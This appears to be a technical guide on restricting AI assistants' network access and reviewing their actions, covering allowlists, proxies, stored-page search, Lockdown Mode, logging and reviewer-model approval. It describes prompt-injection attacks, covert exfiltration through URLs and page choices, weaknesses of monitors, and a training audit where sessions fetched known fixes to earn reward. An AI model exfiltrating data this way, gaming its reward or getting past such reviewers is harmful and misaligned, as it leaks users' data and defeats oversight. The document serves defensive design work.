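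*AgentBouncer*'s tests on programming tasks give some idea of what contaminated input can do. Its reviewer model sees the task description but not the output of the assistant's tools. When the attackers' text was in the description, 14.12% of attacks succeeded, and 7.06% succeeded when it was not. *AgentBouncer* notes that most of the extra successes were actions that weren't clearly harmful, so the gap probably overstates the danger.

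Chrome launched with a simpler version of the design that tracks only the read-writable set. This version limited where the assistant could act, while a separate limit on what it could read was still planned. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the restrictions affect real tasks, and gives no figures for how often the gate admits a wrong site or refuses one the task needs.

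### Access that changes during a job

In Codex's cloud version, the developer's setup script runs first, with full internet access so that it can download the packages the project needs. Before the assistant begins work, Codex removes the job's passwords and keys and, by default, cuts off the internet.

Most of the protection comes from the order of the steps. The assistant isn't running while the secrets and the open connection are available, so a prompt injection can't fool it then. By the time the assistant reads a stranger's text, the secrets are gone and it has no way to send anything out. It can still read the private source code, but Willison's lethal trifecta requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, all at once.

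However, third-party code can run during setup, when a package's install script has access to both the secrets and the whole internet. The two-phase design protects against an assistant being tricked but doesn't address the older problem of malicious packages. GitHub warns of a similar gap in Copilot, whose firewall doesn't cover the configured setup steps.

Claude Code on the web also runs a setup script before the assistant starts, but the script has the same network level as the rest of the session, so installs fail when access is set to None. Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk after setup and reuses it for about a week. Changing the allowed hosts makes the script run again, which seems to rule out installing packages online and then taking the same environment offline. But under the Trusted level, a malicious install script can reach only the domains on the list.

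In the repair job, nobody knew beforehand that a package was missing. The assistant can diagnose the problem offline, but the developer then has to either add the package to the setup script and start again, or allow access to the registry during the assistant's phase.

A switch in the middle of a job may also fail to affect connections that are already open. In OpenShell, an operator can change the network rules of a running sandbox. The proxy applies the new rules to the next web request it inspects, but it doesn't interrupt data already flowing over a connection it isn't inspecting, such as a long-lived stream. Codex and *Avalon-M1* avoid most of this problem by making their change before the assistant's first command.

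*Sandlock* (2026) presents a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It divides a job into stages that run as separate programs, each with its own file and network rules, and uses pipes to pass the output of one stage to the next. For example, one stage could summarise private records with no network access, and the next could send the summary to an outside service, receiving only what the pipe delivers. This suits jobs where the operator knows in advance which step needs the internet. Whoever designs the job must still decide what may go through the pipe.

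### Where the domain is too coarse

Most of these lists work by domain, so a rule that allows a code-hosting site such as GitHub allows all of it. The assistant can then download the library it needs, but it can also upload data to many places and read text that anyone can write, in project descriptions, bug reports and comments. Docker warns operators that this user-generated content could be a route for leaks.

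OpenAI's guide to internet access gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug and links to the bug report on GitHub. The report contains an instruction to run a short script, supposedly to reproduce the bug, but the script sends the project's latest change to a stranger's server. With the "Common dependencies" preset, the request to that server would fail because its domain isn't on the preset's list. Codex would still read the instruction, though, because github.com is on the list.

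Training runs have a different problem with GitHub, because the site may contain the answers. *Avalon-M1* describes this problem in OpenSWE, a set of coding tasks based on projects hosted on GitHub. The trainers had removed the later fix from the sandbox's copy of each project's history, but in one audit afterwards, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the repository or the fix itself from GitHub. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.05. GitHub is a reputable site and no private data leaked, but it was the wrong site for that task because the model was earning its reward by looking up the solution.

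The trainers could not always block GitHub, because setup had to copy repositories and install packages from the network. Instead, they wrote rules for each sandbox that could allow or deny particular hosts, paths and methods, and tightened those rules after setup.

Claude Code on the web handles GitHub through a separate proxy. The proxy limits which branch the assistant can change, and it allows requests to GitHub's API (the interface that programs use) only for repositories that the user has attached to the session. It therefore refuses requests for packaged releases from any other project. The assistant can still read individual files from other public repositories, because those files come from a different domain that is on the Trusted list.

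### Rules for paths, methods and programs

Operators without a purpose-built proxy can write rules narrower than a domain rule. Each extra detail a rule checks lets it distinguish between uses of a site that a domain rule would treat the same.

| The rule checks | Example | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | `github.com` | This site from other sites |
| Path | Only addresses under `/project-1/` | One project from the rest of the site |
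| Method | GET but not POST | Most downloads from most uploads |
| Program | Only the package installer may connect | The installer from other programs in the sandbox |
| Content and purpose | A request body that the task explains | A needed upload from a suspicious one |

A rule in Copilot's firewall can list either a domain or a full address. A full address allows only that protocol and host, and only paths at or below the one given. Limiting paths works well when a site arranges its addresses by owner and project. Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to HTTP methods meant for reading.

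OpenShell combines these conditions and adds the identity of the program. Its proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same block of the policy. In NVIDIA's example, the installers pip and uv may connect to the Python registry. The proxy would block a script in the project folder that tried to reach the registry through another program. That rule does not inspect requests, so it does not limit what the permitted programs send.

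Detailed rules are also easier to get wrong. NVIDIA shows how to give a program read-only access to GitHub's API and then add permission to post bug reports, using the path `/repos/*/issues`. In OpenShell, a single asterisk matches exactly one part of the path. GitHub's addresses have two parts in that position, the owner and the project, so the rule would not match a request to post a bug report. The operator would notice this mistake as soon as a report failed to post, but no failed request would reveal a rule that allows too much.

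### Judging each request in context

Path and method rules are not enough to determine whether an upload belongs to the job. AgentBouncer tries to decide this for each request. Its proxy represents the request as an operation (the method), a target (the full address) and the body. It first looks for an earlier decision from the same job or a match in a fixed list of 60 permissions for routine operations. If it finds neither, it sends the request to a reviewer model, along with the user's task, the running command and the assistant's explanation for that command.

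The reviewer model judges how necessary and how safe each request is. It refuses unsafe requests, however useful, and allows safe ones that the task clearly needs. The less obvious the need, the more confident it has to be that the request is safe. This allows some exploration, because a programmer often can't tell in advance whether a page will help.

One test attack was designed to make the assistant read a configuration file and post its contents to a server whose name suggested a usage-statistics service. The attackers delivered it in four ways. In three of them, the reviewer model allowed the assistant to read the file, which was harmless in itself. It refused the POST every time, on the grounds that the content had nothing to do with that destination. A rule based only on the file or only on the method could not have made that distinction.

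*AgentBouncer* also tested AgentSentinel, an earlier system whose reviewer model isn't given a request's full address or body. In 100 attacks that used the network, AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer did so twice. The systems differ in other ways, so the extra detail may not explain the whole gap, but this is the most direct evidence here that reading the request helps.

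AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of the 340 test attacks, which targeted files and running programs as well as the network, from 99.41% to 10.59%. The assistant completed about as many programming tasks as without supervision. The reviewer model made 7.8 decisions per task on average, and supervision added 47 seconds to a task that had taken about a minute.

When the researchers removed the reviewer model and refused everything outside the fixed profile, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The main cause was that the profile did not let the assistant write to the project's files. A network allowlist would not block those writes, so the drop should not be used to judge fixed lists of sites. It does show how badly a general-purpose policy can fail when its author hasn't worked out what the job requires.

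Reading the content can also miss leaks, because data can take forms that a reviewer won't recognise. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents a system that confines coding assistants to compartments with their own permissions, and acknowledges that the system controls where data can go but not what it encodes. Scanning for known patterns, such as the format of a password, catches only careless leaks. The paper suggests either tracking sensitive data from the moment a program reads it, or never giving one compartment both sensitive data and a way to send data out. The second suggestion resembles Sandlock's stages and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the data.

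### OpenAI's objection to trusted-site lists

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that a list of trusted sites is not enough to stop an assistant from leaking data through the web addresses it opens. The post, which covers ChatGPT and similar assistants that browse on a user's behalf, raises two objections to relying on such a list.

Checking sites against a list of trusted domains has two problems. First, many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an assistant can start on a trusted domain and end up on an attacker's. A check that looks only at the first domain will miss this. Second, users' interests go well beyond the best-known sites, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages. Users who see many false alarms learn to click through warnings without thinking, including warnings about real attacks.

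OpenAI instead checks the exact address rather than the site. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded it as public. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

The redirect objection is weaker against the restricted connections described so far. A redirect normally sends the program a new address, which the program then requests. If every request must pass through the proxy, the proxy checks the new address against the allowlist too. The objection applies when the only check happens as the assistant picks a link, which may be the case in a browsing product that doesn't send every request through a checkpoint.

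The objection about warnings depends on how many unlisted sites a job needs. OpenAI is right that this number is large and unpredictable for general browsing, but a programming job needs far fewer sites. Docker's example of a strict policy for installing packages has five entries, which cover GitHub and the package registries for three programming languages, although the operator must also add the domain of the assistant's own model. Most of what a typical job downloads comes from registries that a maker can list in advance, so refusals should be rarer. When the proxy does refuse a request, it can return an error to the assistant instead of warning the user, so users don't get into the habit of clicking "allow".

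OpenAI's own products follow this division, with preset lists of domains for Codex's commands and the exact-address rule for browsing. Some jobs require both programming and general browsing, though. A developer's assistant may install a package from a listed registry and then meet an error that only a forum thread explains. Whoever writes the allowlist can't know in advance which thread the assistant will need.

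## Letting the assistant read without letting it send

An operator who can't predict which forum thread the assistant will need could let it read any page on the web but forbid it to send anything. This is less safe than it seems. Reading a page normally leaves the site unchanged, but the assistant first has to send a request for the page to whoever runs the site.

### Why fetching a page sends a message

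Even a GET request can send data out in its address. When someone searches a shop's website, for example, the search words usually appear in the address of the results page. OpenAI explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If a prompt injection causes the assistant to request an address on an attacker's site that contains the title of a private document, the attacker has the title as soon as the request arrives, even if there is no page at that address.

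An assistant can also request addresses in the background to load an image or preview a link, so the title might never appear in the chat and the user may not notice.

Operators can limit what these requests carry in three ways. They can allow only request methods meant for reading, allow only addresses that are already public, or give the assistant stored copies so that no request reaches the site. Each option is stricter than the one before and puts more of the web out of reach.

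### Allowing only methods meant for reading

In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a developer who turns on internet access can limit it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. GET fetches a page, HEAD fetches only the page's headers, which give details such as its size, and OPTIONS checks which methods the server accepts. Codex then blocks POST, PUT, PATCH, DELETE and all other methods, most of which are meant to submit, change or remove something. A developer can use this limit together with the domain list.

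The rule mainly prevents unwanted actions. The assistant can't publish a package or place an order on a site that requires a POST to do so. It also can't upload a file in a POST body. In OpenAI's example of a bug report with a hidden instruction, the planted script uses POST to send out the project's latest change. The rule would block that request even if the stranger's server were on the allowlist.

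However, GET requests are harmless only by convention. Under web standards, they should not change anything important, but a server's owner can make them do so. Some sites cancel a subscription or confirm a sign-up when a visitor opens a link. The rule also lets the assistant write the address of any GET, HEAD or OPTIONS request, so it doesn't prevent the leak of the document's title.

Some reading needs POST as well. Git sends a POST request when it downloads a project's history over the web, and many services accept complicated queries only as POST requests. If the proxy supports rules for individual paths, an operator can allow POST for the paths involved.

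### How much an address can carry

People who protect company networks encountered the limits of scanning for known secrets before AI assistants existed. Borders and Prakash point out in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* that scanners miss data that someone has encrypted or disguised.

Borders's patent application *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* proposes measuring the most information that could be leaking, instead of looking for secrets. Most web traffic repeats earlier traffic or follows from something outside the sender's control, such as the rules of the protocol or a message from the server. Subtracting all that leaves the information that could have come from the computer itself. On real browsing traffic, Borders's algorithms discounted 98.5% of the bytes they measured.

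The same reasoning gives a ceiling for an assistant's requests. When the assistant writes the address itself, the ceiling from the earlier example is 12,000 bits per request, or 2,000 characters at 6 bits each. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into that more than 46 times. Limiting the method doesn't lower this ceiling at all. (Headers can hold text too, so a careful operator has the proxy set them.)

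If the assistant can only choose among 1,000 public pages, each choice can leak at most about 9.97 bits, so leaking the same key would take at least 26 choices.

| Rule | What the assistant still controls | Most that one request can carry to an outside site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading methods only | The text of the address | 12,000 bits, for 2,000 characters and 64 symbols |
| Public addresses only | Which page to open | About 10 bits, for 1,000 pages |
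| Stored copies only | Which copy to read | 0 bits |

These are upper bounds, and a real leak would probably carry less. Like the earlier sum, they leave out timing, but a defender can use them without knowing the attacker's method. The 1,000 pages are those whose visits the attacker can see. An index may hold billions of other pages, but visits to honest sites don't help an attacker who can't read their logs.

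How much an assistant can leak through its choice of pages depends more on how many requests it makes than on how many pages are available. Each request can carry about 10 bits when there are a thousand pages to choose from and about 20 bits when there are a million, so a thousandfold increase in pages only doubles the maximum leak. Doubling the number of requests also doubles it. An operator worried about leaks should therefore limit how many pages the assistant may fetch in one job.

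The length of the secret matters too. A limit of about 10 bits per request makes it much harder to steal a key and prevents anyone from copying a large file in a reasonable time. It gives little protection to a four-digit code, which has about 13 bits, and none to the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company has agreed to a merger.

### Fetching only addresses that are already public

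OpenAI's exact-address rule lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if an independent index lists it. OpenAI fills the index with a crawler, a program that scans public pages as a search engine does. The rule relies on the idea that an address already on the public web is unlikely to contain a particular user's private data.

The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If it did, the index could pick up an address containing somebody's secret from a chat, and the check would then treat that address as public. The whole address has to match because a site's search page may be in the index, but words added to the end of its address could be private.

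When an address isn't in the index and ChatGPT doesn't try another site, the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, which the user can copy, open or ignore. Users would probably notice their own email address in the link, but few could recognise disguised data in a long string of characters.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this protection Safe Url and explains why it acts on what the assistant sends out. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the assistant) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Filters that look for malicious text address the source. According to OpenAI, the best attacks now resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. It considers filters unreliable against these attacks because spotting one is as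 hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context. OpenAI therefore limits the sink as well. Similarly, a company might cap the refunds that a customer service worker can give because it knows some customers will mislead the worker.

Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Covering searches makes sense because the assistant writes search queries as free text.

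The exact-address rule suits the developer in the repair job. A forum thread from last year is probably in the index, whichever forum it is on, so nobody has to predict the site. The rule works less well for a page published this morning, a document shared by private link, or a timetable whose address contains the date of travel. The crawler is unlikely to have recorded these addresses, so the user gets a warning or the assistant has to look elsewhere.

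OpenAI promises only that the rule prevents the assistant from quietly leaking a user's data through an address it fetches, not that the page is accurate or free of hostile instructions. OpenAI published the details in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security blogger's account of the paper, small leaks remain possible, which OpenAI acknowledges. The blogger still considers the rule a significant improvement, and believes that once a user types an address, ChatGPT also accepts it for the rest of that chat.

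Embrace The Red suggests two additions. ChatGPT could keep each response for a few minutes, so that a repeated request never leaves OpenAI, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Refusing repeats firmly limits how much data can leak if the attacker can watch only a few public pages. With 20 pages and no repeats, the assistant's choices can carry less than 63 bits in total, however long the session lasts. With 1,000 pages, a ban on repeats hardly reduces how much can leak, and 26 choices are still enough to send a 256-bit key.

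The rule protects users only where developers have built it in. Embrace The Red notes that an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps, and warns that some OpenAI developers may not know to use the current one. If an assistant can also run commands, a check in its page-fetching tool doesn't apply to commands that open their own connections. To cover those, the proxy would have to decrypt each request and look up its full address in the index.

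### Fetching only addresses from the conversation

Anthropic used a related rule for a tool that lets its Claude models fetch web pages for developers' applications. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *Web fetch tool*, the tool could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user's messages, the application's own tools, or earlier searches and fetched pages. It could not fetch addresses that Claude had made up or that came from Claude's code-running tools on Anthropic's servers.

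The tool also rejected addresses longer than 250 characters, but most of the protection comes from the ban on writing new addresses. The cap alone would do little to prevent leaks, because 250 characters drawn from 64 symbols can carry 1,500 bits, almost enough for six 256-bit keys.

Anthropic's rule doesn't need an index, so it accepts new pages and private links that a user has pasted in. But any page the assistant fetches, including one an attacker wrote, can add addresses to the permitted set. OpenAI's rule permits an address only if the crawler has found it independently.

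Anthropic acknowledged that some risk of leaks remained. It advised concerned developers to turn the tool off, restrict it to known domains, or cap the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default. In the example with 1,000 pages, a cap of five fetches would keep the total leak below 50 bits.

### Serving stored copies

The assistant can read copies of web pages that a crawler saved earlier. The site's owner can see the crawler's visit, which had nothing to do with the user, but never sees a request from the assistant. The assistant therefore sends the site no information through the addresses it requests.

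Limiting an assistant to stored copies is the strictest of the three rules and in some ways the easiest to enforce. The proxy only has to block every destination except the server that holds the copies, which it can do without decrypting any traffic.

The ceiling stays at zero only if the server never fetches a missing page on demand, because fetching it would send the address the assistant requested to the outside site. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a version for organisations in which ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that is missing from OpenAI's index and cache. The user can instead upload the material, paste in the text or suggest another address.

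Search queries still go to whoever runs the index. With OpenAI's stored search, that is OpenAI, which is already processing the conversation. With live search, an outside search company may also receive the query, and OpenAI presents stored search partly as a way to make this less likely.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar service for models that run on its Bedrock platform. According to AWS's *Web Search*, a search returns titles, addresses and short extracts from Amazon's own index, and a fetch returns the saved text of a page. If there is no saved text, the model may tell the user or answer from the best information it has. Telling the user is better for an operator, because an answer built from other material can look as complete as one based on the page.

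### Settings that switch between stored and live pages

Codex searches stored pages by default, but the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for programs, uses live search by default. Developers can limit it to stored pages by setting `external_web_access` to false. An older version of the search tool ignores this setting and keeps live access on, so developers who use it may wrongly believe they have turned live access off. OpenAI's Agents API also uses live search by default, but developers can choose stored pages or no search instead.

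AWS uses the same setting and also leaves it on, but live access requires a permission that an administrator has to grant. Bedrock's standard full-access policy doesn't include that permission. If the setting is on but the permission is missing, the model answers from stored pages and reports that it couldn't get live access.

For now, granting the permission stops the refusals but doesn't provide live pages, because AWS still serves every search and fetch from stored copies. AWS warns that a future release may use the permission to allow live retrieval. An administrator who grants it now just to stop the refusals might later find requests leaving AWS. Turning the setting off is safer, because it avoids the refusals without the permission.

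In June 2026, OpenAI added a new web search mode to Codex. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a mode in which search queries run live, but Codex can open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. Developers get fresher search results, and Codex still can't open an address it made up without the servers' approval.

### What stored pages leave out

A stored collection never covers the whole web. According to OpenAI, a page may be missing or out of date because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or builds its pages with scripts that the crawler can't handle, or because the page is new, rarely visited or deep in the site. OpenAI updates some pages quickly, but it doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a particular time.

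In the repair job, stored pages would probably be enough if the spreadsheet package had been failing in the same way for months. If the fault came from a version released yesterday, the collection might not include an explanation yet, and the assistant might apply advice for the previous version to the new one. Search results don't always show when OpenAI saved a page, so the developer may not be able to tell that the advice is old.

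OpenAI therefore recommends offline search for general research on stable subjects, and advises against it for work that needs the latest information or proof of what a page contained at a certain time. Offline search is also a poor fit for shopping, because the price and stock shown on a saved product page may have changed and the assistant can't place the order.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror applies the same idea to software. The operator keeps copies of packages on a server inside the network and sets the installer to use that server. In the repair job, the assistant gets the spreadsheet package from the mirror and sends nothing to the public registry.

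Some mirrors hold a complete copy of a registry or a selection chosen by the operator. Others start empty and fetch each package the first time someone requests it. These take less storage and preparation, but when a package is missing, they send its name, which the assistant may have written, to the public registry. An operator who wants nothing to leave has to fill the mirror beforehand and have it refuse requests for anything else.

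If a developer can name the packages in advance, the online set-up phase in Codex's cloud version can install them without a mirror. A mirror is more useful when a package turns out to be missing halfway through the work, as in the repair job, because the assistant can install it without waiting for the developer to restart the set-up.

A malicious package does the same harm whether the assistant installs it from a mirror or from the original registry. Operators can hold back new versions for a few days so that other people have time to discover problems, but this also delays urgent fixes.

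### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, combines stored pages with several other restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced it for organisations, especially people such as executives and security teams who face a higher risk of attack. In June 2026, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves.

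The design deals with the last stage of a theft. It assumes that a prompt injection may succeed, and removes or limits the features that could then send data to the attacker. Where OpenAI can't guarantee that a feature is safe by fixed rules, it turns the feature off. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, gives the following effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, so results may be missing or old |
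| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web; users can still upload images, and image generation still works |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks in a browser | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its shared editor | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can use files that the user uploads |
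| Apps on personal and self-service business accounts | No live access to outside services and no changes to them, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in workspaces that an organisation manages | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex's network access | No change |

Images are restricted because ChatGPT has to request an image's address to display it, and that request can leak data just as a request for a page can.

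Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode completely instead of restricting its internet connection. ChatGPT can still answer questions from stored pages, but it can't fill in a form or complete an errand. The setting doesn't change network access for Codex, which does operate a computer, so a developer who gives Codex unrestricted access gets no protection there from Lockdown Mode.

Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, such as when one question needs a live page, without affecting the others. Memory stays on, though, so a cautious user would assume that ChatGPT may bring details from earlier locked chats into the unlocked one.

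OpenAI doesn't claim that Lockdown Mode prevents prompt injection or guarantees that no data will leave. It says risk may remain from the apps a user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques.

### Hostile pages and connected apps

Stored copies include whatever an attacker wrote on the original page. If the crawler saves a forum thread containing hidden instructions, the assistant reads them just as it would on the live site. The attacker has less control over timing, because the text has to be there when the crawler visits. But the instructions can still lead the assistant to give a wrong answer or delete the wrong file, even if it has no connection to the attacker.

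An assistant that reads only stored web pages can still send data out through connected apps, for example by emailing it or adding it to a shared document. Restrictions on web requests don't cover these actions, so the operator has to set separate rules for the apps to limit them.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode leaves those rules to the administrator. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the administrator doesn't trust. For trusted apps, it considers actions that only read data less risky than actions that write it, because reading changes nothing that an outsider could see. Reading can still give the assistant sensitive material that it might leak some other way. OpenAI recommends allowing write actions only if the administrator is confident that only trusted people can see the results.

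It can be hard to know who will be able to read what the assistant writes. A comment on an internal document seems private, but the document may be open to a contractor or a customer, and its owner can change who sees it at any time. The administrator may have approved the action when only colleagues could read the result.

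## Watching the traffic and approving exceptions

Rules can settle most requests before anyone looks at them. But some requests fall outside the rules, such as a visit to a forum that isn't on the allowlist, and some that the rules permit turn out to be harmful. People use "monitoring" to mean any of three ways of handling these requests, each of which stops different harms.

| Activity | When it happens | What it can still stop |
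|---|---|---|
| Recording | As the request passes | Nothing by itself |
| Judging | Before the request leaves | The leak, purchase or deletion |
| Reviewing afterwards | Minutes to weeks later | Further harm, such as the use of a stolen key or a repeat of the same mistake |

Suppose the assistant in the repair job sends a file containing a database password and a customer list to a stranger's server. Someone who reads the record that evening can change the password, which helps if the stranger hasn't used it yet, but can't get the customer list back.

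The advantage of reviewing traffic afterwards is that patterns are easier to find in a record of the whole session. For example, an assistant that leaks an encryption key through its choice of public pages makes dozens of requests, each of which looks harmless on its own.

### What a useful record holds

A reviewer needs to know which assistant made a request, what task it was working on, where the request went, what it contained, and who or what allowed it. Codex can export most of this in OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs. The export is off by default, so an operator has to turn it on before the work starts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses these logs.

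| What a reviewer needs | What Codex can export |
|---|---|
| Assistant | The program and its version, with the model and the sandbox and approval settings for each conversation |
| Task | The length of the user's prompt, and its text only if the operator asks for it |
| Destination | The network proxy's decisions to allow or deny a connection |
| Content | A snippet of each tool's output |
| Decision | Whether an action got approval, and whether a setting or the user gave it |

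Leaving prompt text out of the logs by default protects privacy but makes the record harder to use. In the repair job, a reviewer could see that the assistant had asked to visit a forum, but not that the developer had asked it to fix a crash. OpenAI turns on prompt logging for its own staff. The company explains that ordinary security logs show a program starting or trying to connect, but not what the user wanted.

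The content column is also incomplete. A command's output may not include the body of the request it sent, and a proxy can't record that body unless it decrypts the traffic.

Codex sends its events in batches, so they may arrive too late for anyone to intervene. If the command-line version has no network access, the events can't reach an outside log server. An operator who wants both an offline assistant and a central record has to make an exception for the log server.

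Few developers seem to keep records of what their AI assistants do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding assistants. 20% reported logging or auditing the assistant's actions, while 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky ones.

### Reading the record afterwards

At OpenAI, later review starts with an alert from the software that protects employees' computers. A second AI system then reads the Codex logs for that session, including the original prompt, the tools used, the approvals and any connection the proxy blocked. The security team uses this analysis to decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something that needs a response.

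The company also counts how often its network rules block a request or require approval, to find rules that need changing. Finding these rules is probably the most dependable benefit of a log, because it doesn't require anyone to catch a theft in progress.

### Codex's auto-review

In Codex, the assistant can act freely inside its sandbox but has to ask before doing anything outside it. By default, the user answers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these questions to a reviewer model, which is a second copy of Codex with a narrower job. The sandbox's limits stay the same. Auto-review covers:

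- commands that need to run outside the sandbox
- network requests that the sandbox or its policy has blocked
- edits to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to connected apps and tools that require approval
- visits by the browser tool to a new site

The reviewer model reads the proposed action and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript normally includes the user's messages, the assistant's visible updates, and its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer model looks for data exfiltration, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions.

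Whether an action can go ahead depends on its assessed risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has also given sufficient authorisation and no rule forbids it. The policy does not allow critical-risk actions.

In the repair job, a request to read a forum thread about the error would probably count as low risk, since the transcript shows the crash and the error message. A request to post the project's configuration file there should fail, because nothing in the developer's instructions calls for it.

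Auto-review blocks an action if the review crashes, times out or produces an unreadable answer. After a timeout, Codex tells the assistant that the timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous. After a refusal, Codex gives the assistant the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. Codex ends the assistant's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer model still checks the retry and can refuse it again.

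*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The assistant found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

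In tests on artificial cases described in the same post, the reviewer model refused 90.3% of actions in which the assistant went too far on its own initiative, and 99.3% of those in which a prompt injection led the assistant to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. But OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and the company doesn't offer it as a guarantee.

A more basic limit is that auto-review never checks an action the sandbox already permits. If the operator has put a code-hosting site on the allowlist, the assistant can upload private code there without review.

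### A reviewer that can't read the page

Codex's reviewer model reads tool results for evidence, so hidden instructions on a web page can reach it too. Google designed Chrome's reviewer model, the User Alignment Critic, to avoid this. Parker explains that the critic checks each action after the planner proposes it. Like the gate for Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, the critic receives no unfiltered web content. It gets only metadata about the action, so a page can't steer it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and returns the reason to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

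Parker acknowledges that this leaves the critic with less context. In the grocery errand, suppose the planner proposes buying two kilograms of butter. The recipe may be for a wedding cake, or a hostile page may have changed the quantity. The critic can't check without the recipe. Butter is a plausible purchase for a recipe, so the critic might well approve it in both cases.

Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a reviewer model replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the assistant's explanations. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the assistant tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer model can't check whether the assistant looked up that ID or invented it.

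Anthropic accepts the loss of context from hiding tool results because hostile text gets in through them. It also found that the missing text seldom matters. For example, posting a file of passwords to an outside server conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. When Anthropic included the tool results and the assistant's explanations, the reviewer model got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions, perhaps because the explanations made them look reasonable. The reviewer missed the fewest such actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

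The reviewer model works in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for consent.

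Those figures date from the feature's early months. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### When a person approves

The person who set the task usually knows best what it was meant to include, so there is good reason to ask them about exceptions. Chrome prompts the user only before actions with serious consequences. Parker lists visits to banking and medical sites, sign-ins with a saved password, purchases and messages.

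Coding assistants have traditionally asked for permission far more often. Anthropic warned of approval fatigue when it announced Claude Code's sandbox in 2025, saying that people who click "approve" too often stop paying attention to what they approve. It reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not safety, since an operator could eliminate every prompt by allowing everything. To show that the sandbox also made the work safer, Anthropic would have needed to count harmful actions with and without it.

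*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who weren't programmers supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed each one.

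Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which left the decision until an action came up. People then approved most of the actions they had asked to review. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133.

### How often people simply approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. OpenAI's reviewer model approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. High approval rates are weak evidence of careless review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

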